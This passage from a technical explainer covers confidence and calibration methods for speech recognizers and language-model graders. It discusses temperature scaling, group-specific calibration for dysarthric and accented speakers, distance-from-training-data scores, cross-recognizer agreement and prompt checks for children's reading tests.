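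An operator without access to the model's probabilities can run it several times on the same input, with some randomness, and see whether the answers agree. If five runs grade an essay 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2, the entropy of the grades is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67, whereas five identical grades give 0. But each run costs as much as the first. At the prices Burleigh reports, a thousand grading decisions by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.64, so five runs would cost $8.20, compared with $9.49 for a single run of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

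Another approach is to train a separate program to predict errors. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, trained a small network to find tokens that Whisper got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.7. Its inputs included the top probability, its gap to the second-highest, the entropy, the token itself and a summary of the first three seconds of audio. The network caught about 70% of these confident errors, but only about 30% of the tokens it marked were confident errors. Such a predictor takes little compute to run, but training it requires recordings with known transcripts. They trained theirs on speech with added noise, and a clinic would need labeled dysarthric speech to train one for its patients with dysarthria.

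The operator can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a number. Burleigh's prompt has the model give its judgment and then answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, "What is the probability that your scoring judgment is correct?" This method works through any interface and adds only a few tokens to the response.

| Method | What the operator needs | Extra cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | The model's probabilities | Almost none |
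| Agreement among repeated samples | Only the outputs | A full run for each additional sample |
| Trained error predictor | Internal values and labeled training examples | Small after training |
| Stated probability | Only the text of the response | A few tokens |

Models' stated probabilities used to be poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Burleigh cites earlier tests in which GPT-4's had an AUROC of only 0.627, where 0.5 is chance. Recent models do much better on some tasks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions, dropping one whose answer was disputed. The stated probabilities had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three further answers, which takes more computation to measure, reached only 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are rough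 because each model made only eight or nine errors.

How the operator asks for a model's confidence also changes the number it gives. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the question and kept the answer fixed, the number moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that a program may fail to find a readable number in the response at all. The share of readable answers from the model Mistral ranged from 29% to 100%, depending on the test and the phrasing.

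Two confidence scores for the same answer can also contradict each other. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found that every main model it tested overstated its accuracy in words on a difficult test with ten options per question. In the worst cases, the model spread its token probabilities over many options but still stated high confidence.

### Temperature scaling

An overconfident score can still be useful if the operator corrects it. The usual measure of how much correction it needs is the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts outputs into bins by confidence, often ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct outputs:

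ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (|B<sub>m</sub>|/N) · |acc(B<sub>m</sub>) − conf(B<sub>m</sub>)|

Here B<sub>m</sub> is a bin and N is the total number of outputs. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

The most widely used correction, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax:

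p<sub>v</sub> = exp(z<sub>v</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>u</sub> exp(z<sub>u</sub>/T)

The operator chooses T on labeled examples that the model did not train on, by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the probability of the right answer falls. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 to two dates, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. The transcript doesn't change, because the same date is still the most probable.

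*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, found that the best temperature ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across models. Fitting the temperature cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but it did not help the operator choose which cases to send to a person. For yes-or-no decisions, a single temperature rescales the scores without changing their order, so the least confident tenth contains the same cases as before and the error rate among the rest doesn't change.

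An operator can calibrate a stated probability, even though it has no logits to divide, by measuring how often the model is right when it states each number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) did this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never reverses the order of the scores. Calibration error fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. A language model's raw numbers can therefore be badly off and still carry information that a few hundred labeled cases might recover.

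A single temperature is a compromise between everyone in the labeled sample, and the largest group has the most influence over it. Suppose the clinic's recognizer gives every date a confidence of 0.99, with one other date in contention, and the clinic checks 1,000 calls:

| Callers | Calls | Dates right | Accuracy | Confidence after fitting one temperature | Temperature that would fit this group |
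|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 950 | 931 | 98% | 0.966 | 1.2 |
| With dysarthria | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.966 | 5.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 966 | 96.6% | 0.966 | 1.4 |

The overall calibration error is now exactly zero, but typical callers' scores are about one point too low and the scores for callers with dysarthria are still 27 points too high. Real recognizers usually give somewhat lower confidence to difficult speech, so the gap would be smaller if confidence fell nearly as much as accuracy.

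The best temperature can vary a lot within one model. *MT-CC* (2026) fitted separate temperatures to four subsets of images. They ranged from 1.60 to 3.32 in a classifier that had learned new categories in stages, but only from 1.94 to 2.03 in one that had learned all its categories together. A single temperature is therefore sometimes adequate, and an operator can check this by fitting temperatures separately for different users.

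In *Beyond Global Metrics*, Estevez, Bonomi and colleagues (2025) show that a good overall score can hide poor scores for some groups. They studied a program that estimates from one spoken phrase how likely someone is to have a voice disorder. On their scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing only how common disorders are in the group being tested. Applying a single correction to everyone improved the overall score from 1.80 to 0.65. But when they divided the speakers by age and sex, only men aged 31 to 55 had a good score, and several groups scored well above 1.

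The pooled score mostly reflected differences between age groups. In the test data, 95% of speakers over 55 had a disorder, compared with 26% of those aged 14 to 30. A model given only age and sex was right 83% of the time, the same as the program that analyzed the voice.

Estevez and colleagues then fitted a separate correction for each group. This made the probabilities much better calibrated and improved some of the decisions, but five of the six groups still scored above 0.9. Calibration can't separate cases that the scores don't already separate. For those groups, the corrected probabilities are mainly useful for showing a doctor that one phrase is not enough for a diagnosis.

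A separate correction works better when the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* reports that unfamiliar accents damage calibration far more than discrimination in systems that verify a speaker's identity. Much of this harm should therefore be repairable. Correction looks less promising for language models answering multiple-choice questions. Across four sets of results in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), AUROCs range from 0.66 to 0.78 for English, but only from 0.52 (barely above chance) to 0.66 for languages in non-Latin scripts.

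Unfamiliar input can also make confidence too low. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), one model rated the difficulty of French texts more accurately than English ones (94.7% against 88.7%), but its average stated confidence was lower for French (7.6 against 8.0 on a nine-point scale). A service that used one confidence threshold for both languages would send too many French texts to a person. Lowering confidence for all users with a single temperature would not fix that.

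Separate corrections for each group also require the operator to know which group a user belongs to and to have enough labeled examples from that group. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead vary the correction according to how unusual each input is, so the operator doesn't need to identify groups.

### Confidence in speech recognition

*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) is the most direct test of whether speech recognizers' confidence scores can be used to identify their errors. The researchers ran nine recognizers on 90 three-minute English recordings and aligned the results with correct transcripts. They marked words with confidence below a threshold as likely errors, using the threshold that worked best for each transcript.

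AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Depending on the recognizer, the marks caught between 36% and 64% of the errors, and between 41% and 55% of the marked words were wrong. For Whisper, a recording of average length would contain roughly 37 errors in 466 words. Marking words by confidence would flag about 42 words, only 20 of them wrong, and miss the other 17 errors. These figures are optimistic, because in practice nobody knows the best threshold for a transcript in advance.

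They also exclude 7,489 words that the recognizers left out, because a missing word has no confidence score. This matters for people whose words recognizers tend to drop, such as the whispering speaker in Mansoor and colleagues' tests.

Kuhn and colleagues also had 36 people correct German transcripts while listening to the audio, with and without underlining on the low-confidence words. They removed between 45% and 48% of the errors in every condition, and the underlining made no significant difference. Participants had to keep pace with the recording and could not replay it, so underlining might still help someone who has more time.

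Confidence was more informative about whole recordings than about single words. The rank correlation between a transcript's average confidence and its word error rate ranged from −0.42 to −0.88 across the nine recognizers and was −0.64 or stronger for five of them. A low average is therefore better evidence that a recognizer is transcribing a speaker poorly than a low score on one word is that the word is wrong.

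Speech recognition models make more confident errors when the audio is noisy. Huo and colleagues added speech-shaped noise to 400 recorded sentences and transcribed them with a medium-sized Whisper model. The share of all tokens that were wrong but had a confidence of at least 0.7 rose from 5% with the least noise to 22.4% with the most, when the noise had at least 30 times the power of the speech. These figures exclude text the model had obviously invented, so the full output would have looked worse.

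Whisper's word errors began to rise quickly once the noise was as loud as the speech, but its calibration error stayed fairly stable until the noise was three to ten times as powerful as the speech. Between those levels, Whisper made more mistakes and its confidence fell accordingly, as it should. But its confidence was never very good at separating right tokens from wrong ones. Even with little noise, a threshold set to make the two error rates equal accepted about 25% of the wrong tokens and rejected about 25% of the right ones.

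To fix this, they lowered the temperature-scaled confidence of only the tokens that their error predictor flagged. This cut the calibration error in heavy noise by 58%, from 0.086 to 0.036. But the error doubled from 0.038 to 0.076 in moderate noise, where the noise was about as powerful as the speech or up to three times stronger. They had trained the correction only on heavy noise. A correction built for callers with severe dysarthria could similarly make confidence scores less accurate for callers with mild dysarthria, so the clinic should test it on both groups.

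None of that noise was disordered speech, but Hernandez and colleagues give two examples closer to the clinic's problem. In one, a recognizer returned "rafelles" for "refills" with a confidence of 0.61, which a sensible threshold would catch. In the other, it returned "trained" for "trading" with a confidence of 0.96. The correctly recognized words on either side scored 0.93 and 0.94, so any threshold high enough to reject the error would reject them too.

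Hernandez and colleagues' averages also suggest overconfidence. On recordings of people with mild to moderate dysarthria from the TORGO collection, the recognizer had a word error rate of 10.8%, yet even the utterances with below-average confidence had a mean confidence of 0.954. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the error rate also counts missing words. The researchers also warn that entropy scores may not be well calibrated across conditions.

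The largest sample of impaired speakers comes from Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts (2026), in *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable*. They computed a confidence score for 3,229 speakers of 12 languages by averaging a recognizer's probabilities over the frames of each recording. They had severity labels for 1,875 of the speakers.

| Severity | Mean confidence |
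|---|---|
| Control | 0.920 |
| Mild | 0.918 |
| Moderate | 0.890 |
| Severe | 0.811 |

The rank correlation between confidence and severity was only −0.126. Most of the labeled speakers were controls, which limits how strong a correlation could be. But measures of how distinctly people pronounced their consonants reached −0.52 to −0.56 on much the same speakers. Each language also had its own recognizer, and differences in the recognizers' typical confidence may have weakened the correlation.

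Muller and colleagues compared confidence with clinical severity, not transcription errors, so their result doesn't show how many errors low confidence would fail to flag. The nearly identical confidence scores for controls and people with mild impairment could be correct, since most services in Alsayegh and Masood's tests handled mild dysarthria well.

The result for severe impairment is more worrying because mean confidence was 11 points lower for severe speakers than for controls, whereas the best service in Alsayegh and Masood's tests got 52% of words wrong for severe dysarthria. This comparison is only suggestive, since the speakers and recognizers differ and an average over frames is not a probability that a word is right. Muller and colleagues also found that confidence correlated more strongly with speaking speed (0.50) than with most of their measures of pronunciation. Confidence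 might therefore be low for a slow speaker whose words are clear and high for a fluent speaker who blurs consonants.

### Confidence in automated grading

Burleigh tested stated confidence on 2,100 grading decisions from Khan Academy, an online education provider. High-school students had discussed their answers to four mathematics problems with a chatbot. Three experts judged whether each conversation met a criterion, and the majority's judgment was treated as the correct grade. A small language model made the same judgment and stated its confidence. When its confidence fell below a threshold, the decision went to a larger model from the same company, an arrangement known as a cascade.

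The table measures agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Small model | AUROC | Decisions passed on | Kappa, small model alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone | Cost saving over large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
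| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The Claude cascade performed close to the large model at 76% lower cost, partly because the small model was already good. The cascade achieved about half of the large model's improvement over the small one. Its shortfall of 0.017 against the large model was not statistically significant, but the interval allowed for a loss of up to 0.039. Gemini's small model used only three different confidence values, nearly all close to 100%, so the operator had few options for setting a threshold. The confidence values from GPT's small model gave a usable ranking, but they were so low that almost half the decisions went to the more expensive model.

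Low confidence identified the difficult decisions. Claude Haiku's kappa was 0.831 on the decisions it kept, but would have been 0.211 on the 139 it passed to the larger model. The larger model's kappa on those 139 was only 0.471, so passing a case to a bigger model of the same kind does not guarantee a reliable grade.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the experts themselves, who split two to one on 10% of decisions. Claude Haiku's AUROC was 0.620 on those decisions and 0.876 where the experts agreed. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* argues that high confidence in one label is poorly calibrated when human judges are evenly divided, even if that label wins the vote. For a borderline essay, an operator may do better to report that graders would disagree than to seek a more confident grade.

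*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) instead sends uncertain cases to human graders, after correcting the model's confidence with temperature scaling. On three sets of short answers, the system graded between 35% and 65% of responses by itself while keeping its agreement with experts at a weighted kappa of 0.80 or higher (weighted kappa penalizes large differences more heavily). People still had to grade at least a third of the answers, so the savings were smaller than in Burleigh's best cascade, but the difficult cases reached someone who could overrule the model.

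The other common way to estimate a model's confidence in grading is to run it several times on the same answer. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, ran 14 language models five times on each answer to 14 sets of questions, from essays to chemistry and teaching methods. They compared 14 ways of measuring disagreement between the runs. Some used only the grades, while others compared the written explanations, for example by counting shared words or testing whether one explanation implied another.

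Entropy over the grades ranked best on average for picking out wrong grades, ahead of the most elaborate comparisons of explanations. But its average rank was 4.7 out of 14, so other methods often beat it. For the strongest grader in the case studies, comparing explanations worked better, probably because that grader's explanations were more coherent. The ranking of methods depended more on the question than on the model or the style of prompt, so an operator has to test the methods on the actual exam. Average ranks also don't show how many wrong grades the best method would catch.

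Neither Burleigh nor Li and colleagues report results by student group. Burleigh separates decisions only by whether the experts agreed, and Li and colleagues by model, question and prompting method. A cascade with good overall accuracy could therefore still keep most of the wrong grades it gives to second-language writers.

### Errors that repeat with high confidence

Confidence measures how much higher a model scores one output than the alternatives. It drops when the input fits several outputs about equally well, as with a "nine" that sounds like "five" on a bad phone line, an unfamiliar medicine name, or an essay on the border between two grades. Confidence is most likely to catch errors in cases like these. But when a caller's "fifteenth" closely matches what a speech recognizer has learned as "fifth", no other output scores close to "fifth", and the wrong date gets high confidence.

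Running the model again may only repeat the mistake. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three further attempts, and Claude repeated two of its eight. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that four kinds of error detector all struggled with errors that models made in the same way every time. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, so using a larger model of the same type may not remove them.

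A consistent grading bias, such as the one against hedged answers that Kharchenko and colleagues found, works the same way. Suppose a hedged answer deserves a 3, but a model gives it a 2 in four runs out of five and a 3 in the other. The entropy is fairly low, and a majority vote discards the only fair grade. If the bias is strong enough that all five runs return a 2, the entropy is zero. Asking the model for a probability doesn't solve this, because the learned association between hedging and weak answers can influence both the grade and the model's confidence in it.

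Calibration can reveal the bias only if the operator examines that writer's results separately and the human graders don't share it.

Confidence in correctness also doesn't detect replies that are true but serve the user badly. In Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues' tests, for example, prompts spoken in some accents received short, generic replies. A model could rightly assign a high probability to every sentence in such a reply.

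An operator needs information from outside the model to detect errors that the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection by adding evidence from a second model, which may make different mistakes.

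## Detecting unusual input and disagreement between models

To catch errors the recognizer makes with high confidence, the clinic can measure how much the caller's speech differs from the recognizer's training data. It can also check the transcript against a second source, such as another recognizer's output or, in a reading test, the text the speaker was supposed to read.

### Scoring an input by its distance from the training data

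A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces an answer. An operator can collect the representations of the training examples, describe the region they fill, and score a new input by how far its representation is from that region.

The simplest description is a bell curve in many dimensions. It has a center μ, which is the average representation, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance

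D²(x) = (h(x) − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the representation of the new input. The inverse Σ<sup>−1</sup> gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples hardly vary.

Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and the five training recordings lie at (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4).

1. The center is the average, (3, 3).
2. Both numbers have a variance of 2, and the average product of their deviations from the center is 1.6. The covariance matrix therefore has 2 on the diagonal and 1.6 off it.
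3. Its inverse has about 1.39 on the diagonal and −1.11 off it.
4. A new recording at (5, 5) deviates from the center by (2, 2), and its score is 4 × (1.39 + 1.39 − 1.11 − 1.11) ≈ 2.2.
5. A new recording at (5, 1) deviates by (2, −2), and its score is 4 × (1.39 + 1.39 + 1.11 + 1.11) = 20.

The new recordings, (5, 5) and (5, 1), are both 2.83 units from the center in a straight line. But the two numbers rise and fall together in the training recordings, and (5, 1) breaks that pattern. If typical recordings followed a bell curve with this center and covariance, about a third would lie farther out than (5, 5), and only 1 in 22,000 farther out than (5, 1).

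Real representations are much longer. One with 1,024 numbers has a covariance matrix with 524,800 separate entries, which is far too many to estimate from a few recordings. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) tested remedies for this problem on requests to dialogue systems. With five or ten examples per type of request, shrinkage worked best. It pulls the estimated matrix toward a simpler one.

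### Atypicality and overconfidence

In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues made the first full case for reporting atypicality alongside confidence. Their estimator for classifiers gives each class *y* its own center but uses one covariance matrix for all classes, because a separate matrix for each would need too much data. The atypicality of an input is

a(x) = −max<sub>y</sub> log P(x | y)

which equals half the squared distance to the nearest class center, plus a constant. They compute it from the network's last layer before the output. For language models, they use the negative log-probability of the prompt instead. That sum grows with every word, so a long essay will look more unusual than a short one unless the operator corrects for length.

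To test the link with overconfidence, they sorted images into fifths by atypicality and measured the calibration error in each. The table gives their results for one large image classifier before correction, after fitting a single temperature, and after a correction that depends on atypicality.

| Atypicality of the images | Uncorrected | Single temperature | Atypicality-aware correction |
|---|---|---|---|
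| Lowest fifth | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Second | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| Third | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Fourth | 0.062 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Highest fifth | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.026 |

They also prove that a simplified classifier on normally distributed data becomes more overconfident as inputs become more atypical, and that this effect is larger with less training data.

The atypicality-aware correction multiplies the log-probability of each class by a quadratic function of the input's atypicality, a(x), then adds a constant for that class, so it needs only three parameters plus one per class. It doesn't always improve on scaling with a single temperature. On another image collection with 100 classes, the calibration error in the most atypical fifth was 0.371 uncorrected, 0.105 with a single temperature and 0.109 with the atypicality-aware correction.

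The skin-lesion case is closest to the clinic's problem because the correction had to help underserved people without a record of who they were. The classifier sorted clinical photographs into nine types of skin condition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their correction with a single temperature and with a separate temperature for each group of skin tones. With their correction, the worst-served group had an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the best-served group under the alternatives. The worst-served group's calibration error was 0.072, close to the alternatives' best of 0.062.

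They suggest that separate temperatures did poorly because some groups had too few labeled examples (the darkest skin tones had 555, compared with 1,950 for the lightest). The accuracy comparison is somewhat unfair because the constants in their correction, unlike a temperature, can change which class ranks first. Part of the gain may therefore be unrelated to atypicality. Still, the result suggests that a clinic could adjust its confidence scores for unusual speech without asking callers about their health.

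### Distance scores in speech and language models

Tests on text show that distance scores are much less dependable than the image results suggest. *AP-OOD* (2026) used Mahalanobis distance to detect when a translation model's input came from an unfamiliar source. The AUROC was 0.93 for text about information technology but 0.49, no better than chance, for one collection of news. The average over eight collections was 0.71. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) compared distance scores with several other uncertainty measures on a classifier that separates simple sentences from complex ones. The methods that did well in every language ran the classifier several times with some of its connections randomly switched off.

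The choice of representation explains part of the trouble. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested language models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on eleven datasets. They measured how well each uncertainty score picked out bad answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 is perfect. When they averaged the representation over a whole answer before computing the distance, most results were near or below zero. Computing a distance for every token and averaging those distances worked better on nearly every dataset.

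They also fitted the bell curve only to correct answers, which raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets. The distance then measures how much an answer differs from the model's correct answers rather than from the training data, so it is closer to a measure of competence.

The strongest versions of these distance-based methods combined distances from every layer with the probability of the answer, using weights learned from labeled examples. One scored 0.816 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.405 for probability alone. It added at most 8% to the running time, whereas methods that sample several answers added 315% to 700%. But when the labeled examples came from other tasks, its score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 for probability alone. An operator therefore needs labeled examples from the same task, though a few hundred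 were usually enough.

In speech, distance from typical pronunciation can rank people with dysarthria fairly well. In *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025) fitted 32 bell curves to each sound in typical speech. They used several curves because one sound can have several variants. The English "t" sounds different in "tap", "stop" and "butter", so a single center for "t" would fall between these variants. They then scored each sound in a new recording by its log-likelihood and averaged the scores.

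The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between these scores and the ratings supplied with three collections of dysarthric speech ranged from 0.55 to 0.71. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers report the result from the network's best layer for each collection. Using an older set of acoustic measurements instead of the network's representations lowered the correlation on one collection from 0.62 to 0.18. The method also requires knowing which sounds the speaker intended, so it suits a reading test better than a phone call.

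Choi and colleagues compared their scores with ratings of speech, not with transcription errors. In *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) examined errors in four recognizers. They averaged the representations of all recordings by native English speakers and measured how far each second-language recording was from that average. In OpenAI's Whisper models, the distance rose with the word error rate. NVIDIA's Canary also separated speakers by first language, but its distances were more weakly related to its errors. An operator who used distance to decide which callers to transfer would therefore transfer more callers unnecessarily with Canary than with Whisper.

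Cheng and colleagues also warn that someone could use these representations to profile speakers by background without their consent. A clinic that stores atypicality scores also stores information about its callers' accents and possibly their health.

### Disagreement between recognizers

A second speech recognizer can reveal errors even when the speech seems ordinary. If one recognizer returns "fifth" and the other "fifteenth", at least one is wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. For longer recordings, a program can measure the disagreement by computing the word error rate of one transcript as though the other were correct.

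This comparison is often part of quality estimation, which predicts how accurate a transcript is without a correct version to check it against. *Read What You Hear* (2026) classes both the comparison and rescoring by a language model as external evaluation, as distinct from confidence that comes from the recognizer itself.

Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, trained a program to predict a speech recognizer's true error rate from two measurements. The first was how much the recognizer's transcript differed from that of the best other recognizer available. The second was how closely the transcript matched the audio, as measured by a model that represents speech and text in the same space. They tested the program with over 40 recognizers on 14 collections of recordings. Its estimates were off by less than 10 percentage points on average in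 every setup, including on types of recording it had not trained on.

An estimate of word error rate that is off by several percentage points could still identify a caller whose rate is 60%, but it couldn't show whether a caller is above or below a 5% limit. The collections described include accented speech, medical consultations and air traffic control, but no disordered speech.

Disagreement doesn't always detect errors better than a model's own confidence scores. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a speech recognition system for lectures and interviews, tried several forms of disagreement and model combination to find wrong words, but none reliably outperformed Whisper's confidence scores.

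### Why models can agree on the same mistake

Agreement between the two recognizers is weaker evidence that a date is right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 30% of a caller's dates wrong. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over ten wrong dates, both are right 49% of the time and both give the same wrong date 0.9% of the time, so only 1.8% of the dates they agree on are wrong. Now suppose that whenever one recognizer is wrong, the other gives the same wrong date half the time and the right date otherwise. They then agree on 70% of dates, and 21% of those are wrong.

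Shared errors are likely because developers often train on the same public recordings, start from the same pretrained networks and aim for high scores on the same tests. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) describes two valid transcripts of stuttered speech, one with every repetition and one with only the intended words. It notes that most evaluations use a single reference and reward recognizers for deleting the repetitions. Two recognizers developed this way could both turn "the f-f-fifteenth" into "the fifteenth". The clinic wants that result, but for a speech therapist counting repetitions it is an error, and the recognizers' agreement would conceal it.

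Using a different kind of recognizer helps only partly. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) compared three recognizers from different families on rare words. Two of the three missed the name "Veolan" even in a human recording. A clinic's calls are full of rare words, such as surnames and medicine names. Before relying on agreement between its two recognizers, the clinic should use a labeled sample to measure how often both return the same wrong answer, with a separate measurement for callers with dysarthria.

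### Checking children's speech against a prompt

In a reading test, the operator has the text the child is supposed to read. If the transcript matches it exactly, the recognizer has probably transcribed the child correctly, because a transcription error would rarely produce the right sentence. Conversation has no such text, but the operator can use a language model to check whether the transcript is something a child would plausibly say.

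In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested both checks on speech from Dutch children aged 7 to 11 and English-speaking children in grades 2 to 6. They used the standard large Whisper model and a medium-sized version fine-tuned on children's speech. For conversation, they asked GPT-5 to mark a transcript as wrong if it contained repeated words, stray vowels or words that didn't fit. For a stricter check, they also required both Whisper models to return identical text.

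| Material | Accepted by the check with the fine-tuned model | Errors among those | Accepted when both models also agree | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch reading | 42.1% | 2.8% | 26.6% | 1.7% |
| English reading | 65.9% | 1.8% | 55.9% | 1.6% |
| Dutch conversation | 79.4% | 11.1% | 40.5% | 2.6% |
| English conversation | 51.4% | 16.6% | 21.0% | 2.0% |

Requiring agreement accepted between 21.0% and 55.9% of the utterances, and at most 2.6% of the accepted utterances contained one or more mistakes. For reading, a mistake means that the child had not read the text as written.

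The plausibility check was much weaker alone, because a wrong transcript can still be a sensible sentence, such as "Please move my appointment to the fifth at five thirty." The check also rejects accurate transcripts of children who repeat words. Agreement between the models seems to have removed most of the remaining errors in conversation, but Lathouwers and colleagues don't report results for agreement without the plausibility check, so the contribution of each is unclear. Coverage of English conversation may also be low partly because they divided long recordings at punctuation marks, which the two models placed differently.

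Both models belong to the Whisper family, so they probably share more errors than two unrelated recognizers would. The low error rates show that agreement between such models can still be useful, at least when combined with another check.

### Readers the prompt check leaves out

The prompt check is seriously limited as a tool for reading tests because it accepts children who read correctly but withholds a result for those who misread, the children it is most important to assess.

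Suppose the check accepts 58% of correct readings and 1% of misreadings, rates close to the Dutch results with both models. A child who reads 18 of 20 sentences correctly would have about 10 accepted, and a child who reads only 4 correctly would have 2 or 3. Nearly all the accepted sentences would be correct readings, so if the test scored only those, both children would appear to read almost perfectly.

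Treating every rejected recording as a misreading would also be unfair, because many are correct readings. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the same group applied the prompt check to noisier recordings of Dutch third-graders who were still learning to read. The best recognizer had a word error rate of 70% on a cleaned-up part of this collection. Even so, only 3 of the 424 readings the check accepted from the full collection of 2,343 were wrong. But the check accepted only 421 of the 1,280 correct readings, and 859 (45%) of the 1,919 recordings it rejected were correct.

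When recordings were accepted if any one of three fine-tuned recognizers matched the prompt, the share of correct readings found rose from 33% to 44%, and 97.9% of the accepted recordings were correct. When all three had to match, every accepted recording was correct, but the check found only 5.2% of the correct readings. That was about 67 recordings, too few to show that the true error rate is close to zero.

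The recognizer can also hide a misreading by correcting it. In one of the group's examples, the prompt was "schrapen", the child said "schrappen", and the recognizer returned "schrapen". *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* cites a similar finding by Luo and Wan for synthetic speech, where a recognizer hid real mistakes by writing the intended text.

The error rate among accepted recordings can understate this problem. In the English reading material, children misread 6.7% of the prompts. When both models agreed, 1.6% of the accepted recordings were misreadings, and these made up about 13% of all misreadings in the collection. In the Dutch material, where children misread 54.4% of the prompts, the corresponding share is under 1%. A school that wants to find struggling readers should therefore ask what share of misreadings the check accepts, as well as how often an accepted reading is wrong.

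### Choosing among the signals

The signals differ in which errors they miss, which users they flag unnecessarily and what the operator must have in order to use them.

| Signal | Catches | Misses | Flags unnecessarily | Requirements and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Inputs unlike the training data, even when confidence is high | Errors on inputs that look ordinary to the model | Unusual speakers whom the model serves well | Access to representations; little extra computing |
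| Distance from correct outputs | Outputs unlike those the model gets right | Errors that resemble its successes | Correct but unfamiliar answers | Representations and a few hundred labeled examples; little extra computing |
| Disagreement with a second recognizer | Errors that only one recognizer makes | Errors that both make | Correct transcripts when the second recognizer is wrong | A second run on every recording |
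| Mismatch with a known prompt | Most departures from the expected text | Misreadings that the recognizer corrects | Correct readings that it mishears | The prompt; almost no computing |
| Plausibility judged by a language model | Garbled or out-of-place words | Fluent, sensible errors | Accurate transcripts of repetitions or unusual wording | One language-model request per transcript |

The clinic has no script for its callers, but it can use its calendar in a similar way. If the transcript contains a request for half past five on the fifth and the clinic closes at five, the software can detect the problem without analyzing the speech. If the wrong slot is free, this check misses the error, and the clinic has to use a second recognizer or ask the caller to confirm. If the clinic can run its own recognizer, it can also compute a distance score for every call. Because a caller's way of speaking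 carries over from one sentence to the next, an unusual score can warn of possible errors before the caller mentions a date.

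## Combining evidence across a session to judge the user

One doubtful output is a reason to check that output, but almost every caller gets one eventually. Suppose the clinic's software gets 5% of turns wrong for most callers and 30% wrong for the 2% of callers it serves badly. (A turn is one thing the caller says and the software's response.) A failure is six times as likely with a badly served caller, so each failure multiplies by six the odds that the caller is badly served. One failure raises the chance from 2% to 11%, a second in a row raises it to 42%, and a third to 82%.

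### Wald's sequential test

The clinic can't run an ordinary significance test after every turn and act on the first positive result, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), which covers monitoring prediction models in use, reports that checking a test with a 5% false-alarm rate ten times raised that rate to 21%.

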